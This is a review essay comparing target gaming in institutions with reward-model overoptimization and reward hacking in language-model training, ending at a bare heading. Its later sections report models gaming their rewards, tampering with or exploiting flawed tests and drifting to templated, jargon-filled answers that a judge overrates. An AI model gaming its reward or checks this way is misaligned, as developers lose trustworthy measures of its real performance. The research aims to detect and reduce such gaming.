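# How gaming of targets grows over time: institutions and reward-model training compared

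## Gaming, true performance and two ways to measure pressure

In performance measurement, gaming means raising a rewarded number without improving what the number is meant to measure, or while making it worse. Economists, scholars of public administration and machine-learning researchers have all described it, mostly in separate literatures. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known case from Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for the tails alone. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had started breeding rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

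The Hanoi scheme took months to go wrong. Machine-learning systems often go wrong gradually too. When developers train a model to get high scores from an imperfect automatic scorer, the model tends to improve at first and may get worse as training continues. The equivalent of more training in a school or hospital is much less obvious. It could be the number of years people have worked under a measure, or how much money or how many jobs depend on the result.

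A proxy measure is the number that somebody rewards, such as rat tails delivered, tons produced or a test score. True performance is what the people who chose the number wanted it to measure. They can rarely reward true performance directly. John and colleagues give three reasons: many goals are hard to observe (nobody can count rats continuously), nobody can foresee every response to a reward, and ranking agents consistently requires a single scale.

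An imaginary tutoring centre has ten hours a week for each pupil. Each weekly hour of teaching adds 2 points to both the pupil's knowledge at the end of the year and their score on the final test. Each weekly hour of drill in the test's question formats adds 3 points to the score and nothing to the knowledge. The town then starts paying the centre a bonus that depends on the score.

| | Teaching hours | Drill hours | Test score (proxy measure) | Knowledge (true performance) | Proxy-true gap |
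|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 6 | 26 | 8 | 18 |

Drill counts as gaming here, and the proxy-true gap is the amount by which the proxy measure overstates true performance. For the first two years the bonus raises true performance, because the tutors have idle hours and fill most of them with teaching. By year 2 the idle hours are gone, and from then on each extra hour of drill replaces an hour of teaching.

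The town sees only the test scores. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, points out that a report of targets met can have several explanations. All may be well, or managers may have neglected whatever nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or altered the data. To tell these apart, the town needs an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same thing with no stakes attached. This could be a different test of the same material that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

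The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, was that a pattern seen in past data will "tend to collapse" once someone starts using it for control (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

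### A widening gap is not yet a fall

Neither wording of the law clearly distinguishes a widening gap from a fall in true performance. Between years 1 and 2, the gap at the tutoring centre doubles from 3 points to 6, but the pupils still learn more than before. Between years 2 and 3, they learn less. Someone who looked only at the gap would call both changes "Goodhart's law", but the town should welcome the first change and stop the second.

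Noise alone can produce a harmless gap between a proxy measure and true performance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals true performance plus random error and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for true performance and partly for lucky error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true performance on average, so the gap grows without limit but true performance never falls.

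True performance falls only under a further condition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and examine how measure and goal correlate among the very top scorers as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme merit (the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal), the correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher lowers true performance. They call this strong Goodhart, and use weak Goodhart for cases where pushing further is merely useless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization keeps helping.

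Besides the statistical description in terms of tails, there is a more mechanical one. A measure may track performance well over the range in which people built and checked it, but badly outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data used to build an automatic scorer, it will give longer answers higher scores, and a system trained to raise its score will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls this type of failure extremal Goodhart, notes that the problem may not be visible at all under weak optimization.

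In machine-learning studies, true performance can rise with the amount of training and then fall. An institution matches this pattern only if its true performance also falls. A widening gap between measured and true performance is much easier to document, but it can occur even if true performance never falls. The fall should be measured from the peak. A school that improved by 16 points and then slipped back to 12 points above its starting level would match the pattern, even though its pupils were still better off than at the start.

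The downturn is not universal in machine learning either. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated many small simulated worlds (grids, trees and random networks of states), paired a true reward with an imperfect proxy in each, and increased the pressure to optimize the proxy. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

### Steps, reward models and KL divergence

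The training runs of most interest here involve language models. Developers collect many pairs of responses, each pair answering a single prompt, and record which response a person preferred. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such preferences by giving each response a single score, which is the proxy measure. In each round of training, called a training step, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the language model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

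True performance would be the judgement of careful people, but asking them at every point in a run costs too much. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then trained the language model against one of the smaller ones. They treated the larger model's score, called the gold reward, as the measure of true performance.

Training steps measure how long training has gone on, while KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Each response the trained model produces has one probability under that model and another under the starting model. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats. An unchanged model is at 0 nats. At 1 nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the starting model, and at 3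 nats, about 20 times.

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled the divergence. They caution against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, since a model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

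### Years or stakes

Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes up the proxy measure. In an institution, two plausible counterparts are learning time, which is how long agents have worked under a given measure, and stakes, which are the size of the reward or punishment that depends on the measure.

Gaming may grow over time because people have to find loopholes before they can use them. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, observe that economic models of incentives typically assume agents already know how to manipulate a measure. If they do, gaming should reach its full extent as soon as the reward is introduced and stay there for as long as the reward remains. If agents have to search for loopholes, gaming can grow for years with no change in the reward. John and colleagues argue that almost any kind of search, even random variation, will "sooner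 or later" find the actions that raise the proxy most easily.

The same article also supports measuring pressure by stakes. It reports that many commentators think higher stakes increase the pressure for proxy and goal to diverge. Machine learning has a similar view, since Karwowski and colleagues define optimization pressure without reference to training time. In one of their two set-ups, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by α. Halving α leads to the same behaviour as doubling the reward, so increasing the pressure in their sense amounts to raising the stakes. They solve each simulated world afresh at every setting, so the agent doesn't accumulate experience.

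The tutoring centre shows why records of real institutions often can't establish whether gaming grew because people learned how to do it or because the pressure rose. An hour of drill adds 3 points to the score and an hour of teaching only 2, so a centre that cared only about the bonus and knew these numbers would have drilled for all ten hours from the start. Perhaps the tutors needed three years to find out how well drill works. Or perhaps they knew all along, but the bonus was small in year 1 and the town doubled it every year until it overcame their scruples, which would produce the same table. Stakes often rise over time in real reforms too, because an authority publishes a measure first and attaches money or dismissals once people are used to it. The two causes also interact, since a larger bonus makes it worth searching harder for loopholes.

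Stakes and experience can change independently. Stakes may stay constant for a decade while experience builds up. Activation, when a measure starts to carry rewards or sanctions, may come after agents have known the measure for years, raising the stakes overnight without a similar jump in experience. An authority may also replace one measure with another under the same reward, which keeps the stakes the same but makes much of what agents had learned useless.

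### Four processes behind a change over time

Even when the stakes stay the same, gaming can grow over the years in quite different ways. In the simplest case, a single agent learns. In Li and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and the firm's performance measure responds more to one of them, though neither side knows which. If the worker skips a task and the firm fails to notice, he learns which task he can safely neglect and can then shirk with less risk. Li and colleagues cite the peer reviews that General Electric introduced under Jack Welch as a real case. For the first few years the reviews separated good managers from bad ones, and then employees worked out how to arrange good ratings for everybody.

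Gaming can also spread from agent to agent. Bevan and Hood call this a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the rule that bad money drives out good, because honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming too. Selection can spread gaming even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose a town has ten tutoring centres, two of which drill, and every year it closes the centre with the lowest score and replaces it with a copy of one that drills. After eight years all ten drill, although no centre has changed how it teaches. How fast gaming spreads in these ways depends on how often authorities close or replace agents and how easily agents can watch one another, rather than on how long any agent has been at work.

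Agents who expect to stay may look ahead to future targets. If this year's result sets next year's target, a very good year makes the next target harder to meet, so a prudent manager holds some performance back. This is the ratchet effect. It distorts the record, but it is not gaming in the sense above because it lowers the proxy measure. A centre that could have reached 26 points in year 1 might report 17, then 22, then 26, and the gradual rise would look like learning.

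The authority also learns. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, studied the performance measures of a federal job-training programme in the United States. They found a loop in which officials set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and officials discovered the gaming and rewrote the measure, which sometimes led to new gaming. *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, by the same two economists, turns this loop into a model. Its main prediction is that the correlation between a measure and the true goal should change once the measure is in use. Li and colleagues show that a firm can also benefit from replacing its measure at random intervals, before any gaming occurs, so that workers never find it worthwhile to study the current one.

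A measure can also become less useful without any gaming. ANZSOG's *The public sector performance paradox* (2021), which summarises work by Sandra van Thiel and Frans Leeuw, lists positive learning as one reason this happens, in which everyone becomes good at the task and the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad. Without an audit measure as well, an indicator that no longer separates performers is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

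A training run against a fixed reward model contains only one of the four processes, the learning of a single agent. The language model has no neighbours to imitate and no rival to replace it. (Some responses do win out over others during training, which John and colleagues would count as selection, but this happens inside the one model and is how it learns.) A high score at one step does not raise the standard at the next, so the model gains nothing by holding back. The reward model stays the same unless developers stop to collect new human judgements and retrain it, as Gao and colleagues recommend, which would bring back something like the authority's learning. An institutional record can therefore show the same rise and fall in true performance as a training run, but for a different reason. True performance across a whole school system could fall because schools that drill displaced schools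 that teach, even if no single school had passed its own peak.

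## Reward-model training: how the gold score rises and falls

The standard study of true performance rising and then falling in training is by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Their gold model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing. They trained proxy reward models of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

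They then raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model in steps using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger n means more optimization pressure.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 to 1,000 answers, the top one was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top one was a remark about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single questions, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model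 also scored the pothole remark above the sponge, so even a gold score only approximates what a sensible person would prefer.

### The curve and its peak

For reinforcement learning, the average gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are positive numbers that Gao and colleagues estimated from the data. For best-of-n sampling, the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd), which is a parabola.

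Both formulas were chosen after trying several, so a good fit is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for the parabola is stronger because it was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then also fit data up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The gold score peaks where the slope of d(α − β log d), which is α − β log d − β, equals zero. This happens when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero when α − β log d = 0, at d = exp(α/β). That distance is always e ≈ 2.72 times the distance of the peak.

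Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5. The peak is at d ≈ 2.72 with a gold gain of 1.36, and the gain is gone at d ≈ 7.39. Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against KL divergence, not against steps. But since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the steps in their runs without a penalty, d is roughly proportional to steps. If d grows by 0.01 per step, the run looks like this:

| Step | d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
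|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.31 |
| 272 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
| 600 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 0.62 |
| 739 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak, with the gain staying within about 10% of its maximum from step 200 to step 400. A developer who trains slightly past the peak therefore loses little of the gain, but would also have trouble locating the peak afterwards. The decline is gradual too, unlike in runs where a model finds a loophole and changes its behaviour abruptly.

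The gold score peaks later and higher with a larger proxy. As the proxy grew, α stayed almost the same while β fell smoothly. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from step 272 to step 448 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues interpret the β term mostly as the proxy's failure on answers unlike its training data, and a larger proxy seems to fail more slowly as answers move further from that data. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

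### What the size of the reward does

The obvious way to raise the stakes in a training run is to multiply every reward by the same number. The effect depends on whether the developers also apply a KL penalty.

With a penalty coefficient c, the training objective is the average reward minus c times the KL divergence from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the optimal model, which gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/c). Multiplying all rewards by s changes the exponent to s × reward/c, and so does dividing c by s. Doubling the rewards therefore gives the same optimal model as halving c.

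A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the consequences easy to calculate. A model can give three responses, with starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third response is the worst, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest reward. Suppose, using invented values, that the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 and the penalty coefficient is 0.2.

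| Rewards multiplied by | Probability of the flawed response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.55 |

At low stakes, the first response mainly displaces the mediocre second one, while at high stakes the flawed response displaces the first. True performance therefore rises and then falls as the stakes increase. The calculation does not involve time, because each row after the first gives the end point of a separate, completed training run.

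Training runs take time to reach their end point, and many stop before it. Gao and colleagues trained the same model with various penalties and found that its gold score depended only on how far it had moved from the starting model. A heavier penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve, so they liken the penalty to early stopping. In such runs, the size of the reward relative to the penalty determines how far along the curve the model can eventually go, and the number of training steps determines how far it has gone so far. A model with a heavy penalty may therefore never reach the peak, however long it trains, while one with a light penalty may pass the peak if it trains for enough steps.

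They add that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They ran all their other experiments without a penalty.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the stakes in a simulation and tracks the effect over training steps. It multiplies the reward by factors from 1/16 to 64, leaves the penalty alone, and measures the original objective, which is the unmultiplied reward minus the full penalty. With factors above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while with factors below 1 it never fell but levelled off at a much lower reward. This is only a partial parallel to gaming, because the simulation has no flawed proxy and the fall comes from moving further than the original penalty would have justified.

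Without any penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which response that is. Reward size could then affect only the speed of training, and under the simplest training rule it would. That rule changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction a small change in that weight would alter the average reward. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the gradients by ten, so the model covers the same path about ten times as fast. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result, that true reward rises slowly under this kind of rule if the reward model scores nearly all likely responses alike.

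Developers of language models usually train with Adam instead, which removes most of this effect. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by a preset learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. If all gradients become ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the movement stays the same. Gao and colleagues mention this property in passing as a reason why the scale of their proxy scores probably did not affect their reinforcement-learning results.

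A newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), removes the scale even earlier. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore have the same effect as 10, 20 and 30. If a KL penalty is applied separately after this division, multiplying the rewards also no longer shifts the balance between reward and penalty, and only changing the penalty coefficient does.

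The cancellation isn't perfect. Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator of its fraction, so exactly proportional gradients need not give identical updates, as *GRPO-QPS* (2026) points out. PPO is a bigger exception. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that the scale of rewards was critical to PPO's success on simulated control tasks. It suggests this is because PPO compares rewards with a second network's forecasts, which works badly if the two start out on very different scales. Both effects come from the implementation, and neither resembles an agent trying harder because more is at stake. In a run without a penalty, the result depends almost entirely on the number of steps.

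### Where KL divergence misleads

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

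*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model was trained in legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. That sample is small, but over the full 476 steps the model lost 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 cases, and its answers became longer and full of citations and legal jargon. The KL figures are approximate, and some training programs log KL divergence per token rather than per response, which makes the number far smaller. Even so, the logged KL gave no indication that accuracy had fallen by a third between steps 15 and 45.

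KL divergence was a much better measure within a single method. Gao and colleagues trained language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. It gained less from training because it started out better, and its KL divergence grew less in the same number of steps, so its gold score would peak after more steps. They acknowledge that two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

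Model size mattered more in direct alignment algorithms, a related family of methods that train the language model directly on recorded preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts, with seven penalty coefficients and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured true performance by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one. Performance rose and then fell under all three algorithms, though the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. One possible reason for the difference from Gao and colleagues' result is that the language model in these methods also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model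 is also a larger proxy.

DPO uses no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what the language model could be exploiting. Rafailov and colleagues give a simple example with one prompt and three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons: A is preferred to B in one, and B to A in the other. C is never compared. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B gets exactly the same score on DPO's training objective as one that always answers C. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so training can shift the model towards responses that nobody has judged.

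Their results also help a little to separate the effect of time from that of stakes. The runs with the loosest limits on KL divergence peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The formula R(d) = d(α − β log d) fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

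### How much the preference data allow

A proxy trained on little data should go wrong sooner, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much sooner. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow.

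The rule comes from a selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the proxy has no information about any others. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of m random responses lies at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons (1,200 responses) and 5.2 for 300,000, so five hundred times the data raise the ceiling by little more than a third. A limit of K on KL divergence similarly restricts the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, because a model that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. K should therefore grow with log M. A smaller K gives up some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one risks over-optimization without adding any gain.

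The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest average gold score each proxy could deliver on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the preference labels were free of noise. When noise flipped a third of the labels, the fits still explained around 95% of the variation.

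The rule concerns the height of the peak. Its ceiling is flat past K = log M, so it can't describe how fast true performance falls afterwards, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula can. The rule also doesn't describe change over time. For each test prompt, Aouad and colleagues collected 8,192 responses from a language model without training it further. They either picked the response with the highest proxy score from a sample or reweighted the responses by the exponential of the proxy score times a chosen factor. The reweighting implements Korbak and colleagues' solution, and the factor represents the stakes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with a model in training to future work.

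### Gold scores by training step

For a comparison with institutions, a plot of true performance against training steps would be more useful than one against KL divergence. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) treats training as a damped oscillation and derives a formula for the training reward as a function of steps. The formula explains at least 91% of the variation in the paper's test runs, but the training reward is the proxy. The evidence on true performance comes from individual runs, whose curves don't all have the same shape.

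The most detailed results come from Yang and colleagues, who trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A cheap AI judge scored the answers against a checklist of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger and more expensive judge from a different company also graded the model's answers to separate test questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 200, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it then fell by 21.5 percentage points by step 600.

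The stronger judge might be harsher, but a constant bias would lower its whole curve and couldn't make it turn down while the other curve was still rising. Its errors might also change as the answers change, which is harder to rule out. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the answers and found that they had become less varied and more like templates late in training. The model, the algorithm and the number of steps were the same for both subjects, yet one decline was about seven times as large as the other, so we can't predict the damage from learning time alone.

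Several groups have delayed or reduced the decline. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raised the score every time. The peaks stayed about where they were, but the loss on scientific questions shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% left out and 16.4 with 50%. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on first-draft checklists peaked early and then deteriorated rapidly, while models trained on checklists that the researchers had repeatedly refined against good and varied responses declined only late in training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) expanded the reward model's training data with responses that fool it. The language model then kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps, although its best score barely changed.

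Another remedy limits how much very high scores count. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through an S-shaped function, so that beyond a certain point a higher proxy score adds almost nothing to the reward. Results stayed high and stable during a second pass through the data, while those of two rival methods declined. The function changes the stakes by making an extra point count for less at the top relative to the middle, which multiplying all rewards by one number can't do. This made a difference even though the overall size of the reward hardly matters.

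Some runs show no decline. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) followed several small models on school mathematics problems. Their accuracy made most of its gains in the first 500 steps or so and then flattened out, although the reward was not a fully reliable proxy for accuracy.

Reviewers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce the same pattern, and lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery among the possibilities. Its simplest example is a proxy that always scores one point too high. This proxy still ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response does no harm. The second view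 fits the step-by-step records better. A fall is common when the reward comes from a learned judge and training goes on long enough, but its timing and depth vary a great deal with the quality of the judge.

Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a run into k equal rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, gives an extra gain of βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, going from one round to two adds 0.94, but going from three to four adds only 0.39. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

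Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran RLHF for four rounds of 6,000 steps each, collecting new preferences from a simulated judge before every round. Over-optimization shrank with each round, though some remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains flattened after the third. Starting each round from the original language model was the robust choice. Models that carried over what they had learned in earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization, even with a better reward model.

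## Training runs in which a loophole is found partway

The declines in true performance described so far were mostly gradual. In other runs, a model earns its reward by doing the task as intended for a hundred steps or more, and then within a few dozen steps most of its answers exploit a flaw in the scorer. Machine-learning researchers call this form of gaming reward hacking, though they often use the term for distinct tricks that are easy to count. Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks, where a model earns its reward when its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can pass them by solving the task, or by exploiting a weakness in the tests, for example by tampering with them or fitting only the examples it can see.

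Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They measured true performance with a complete set of tests not used in training. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. They dated the onset of hacking to around step 164, when at least a quarter of answers had exploited a loophole at two checks in a row. The share of answers exploiting a loophole reached about 40% by step 180 and levelled off near 65%.

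True performance was therefore already falling about 60 steps before the onset. Over those steps, the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests. The run had both a gradual and an abrupt decline, and a single curve of true performance doesn't separate them.

### How a rare trick becomes common

A language model picks its answers at random, according to their probabilities, so even a very unlikely answer turns up occasionally. If that answer exploits a loophole, the scorer gives it a high reward, and the training algorithm makes it and similar answers more likely. The model then produces more such answers in the next steps, and the algorithm reinforces those too.

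GRPO reinforces a rare success especially strongly because it scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. Suppose that 1 of 16 answers exploits a loophole and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. GRPO turns these rewards into scores of +3.9 for the successful answer and −0.26 for each failure. If 8 of the other answers had solved the problem honestly, the answer using the loophole would score only +0.9. If all 16 answers use the loophole, they all score 0 and its use stops growing.

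Gaming can't grow until an answer first uses the loophole. If each answer has probability p of using it and each step contains n answers, the chance that at least one answer in a step uses it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average wait is 1 divided by that chance, or roughly 1/(np) steps when use of the loophole is rare.

| Initial probability of the trick | Average wait with 256 answers per step | Average wait with 1,024 answers per step |
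|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | 98 steps |

Chance also has a big effect on when a run finds the loophole. With an average wait of 391 steps, about one run in ten finds it by step 41, and about one in ten still hasn't found it by step 900.

Gaming continues to grow after it first appears, as an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect shows. Its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word, different in each run. The last column below assumes that the odds of the word appearing grow by 25% per step, a rate that fits the two most common words.

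| Initial frequency | Average appearances per step (128 stories) | Steps until half the stories contain the word | Steps expected if the odds grow 25% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 |
| 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 26 |
| 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | 29 |

The three words that appeared less than once per step took much longer than steady growth would predict, probably because most early steps contained nothing to reinforce. However, the initial frequencies are rough, since those of the rarest words match counts of only 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories. The words also differ in how easily they fit into the story. The rarest was "Tuesday", while "copper" could describe a key or a leaf.

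Prime Intellect found that, with longer prompts containing several writing rules, the hidden word appeared in almost no answers at first, rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps, and then took over. The variation in hidden reward between answers peaked within two steps of the takeover. This follows almost entirely from arithmetic, since a yes-or-no outcome varies most when it is split evenly.

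Hacking may not be visible in the training reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides answers into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and points out that the average reward depends only on the combined share of correct answers and hacks. If correct answers fall from 40% to 30% while hacks rise from 10% to 40%, the reward rises from 50% to 70%. Early in training, both shares can grow as rejected answers decline, so true performance may improve for a while even as hacking spreads.

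Exploitation seems to take over a training run abruptly only when a distinct trick earns a lot of reward. When a scorer makes many small mistakes, exploitation can build up alongside real progress. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked models during training as an AI judge scored their answers to medical and scientific questions against checklists. It counted how many of the checklist items for which a model newly gained credit were rejected by a panel of stronger judges. The models increasingly exploited the training judge's errors, but they also made real improvements. Using a stronger training judge reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

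### Sharp drops as models get larger

The best-known early study of sudden reward hacking is mostly about model size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and an Atari video game. They tested nine flawed rewards and measured the true reward separately. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, how finely the agents could control their actions, the noise in their observations, and the length of training.

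More capable agents earned a lower true reward under five of the nine flawed rewards, and four of the drops were sharp. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging car and left it stuck. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway, which were more numerous, no longer had to slow down.

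These sharp drops appear in comparisons between agents of different sizes, so they don't show that any single agent changed suddenly during training. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in the Atari game, where the proxy and true rewards rose together at first and then the true reward fell. That pattern is closer to the smooth curve found with learned reward models.

Later evidence on capability is mixed. Prime Intellect repeated part of its experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. This model started hacking later than the 1-billion-parameter model under all three versions of the prompt, though only two steps later in one of them. A larger model can carry out harder tricks, but it also solves more tasks honestly, which reduces the advantage of a trick.

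### Steps, samples and the order of problems

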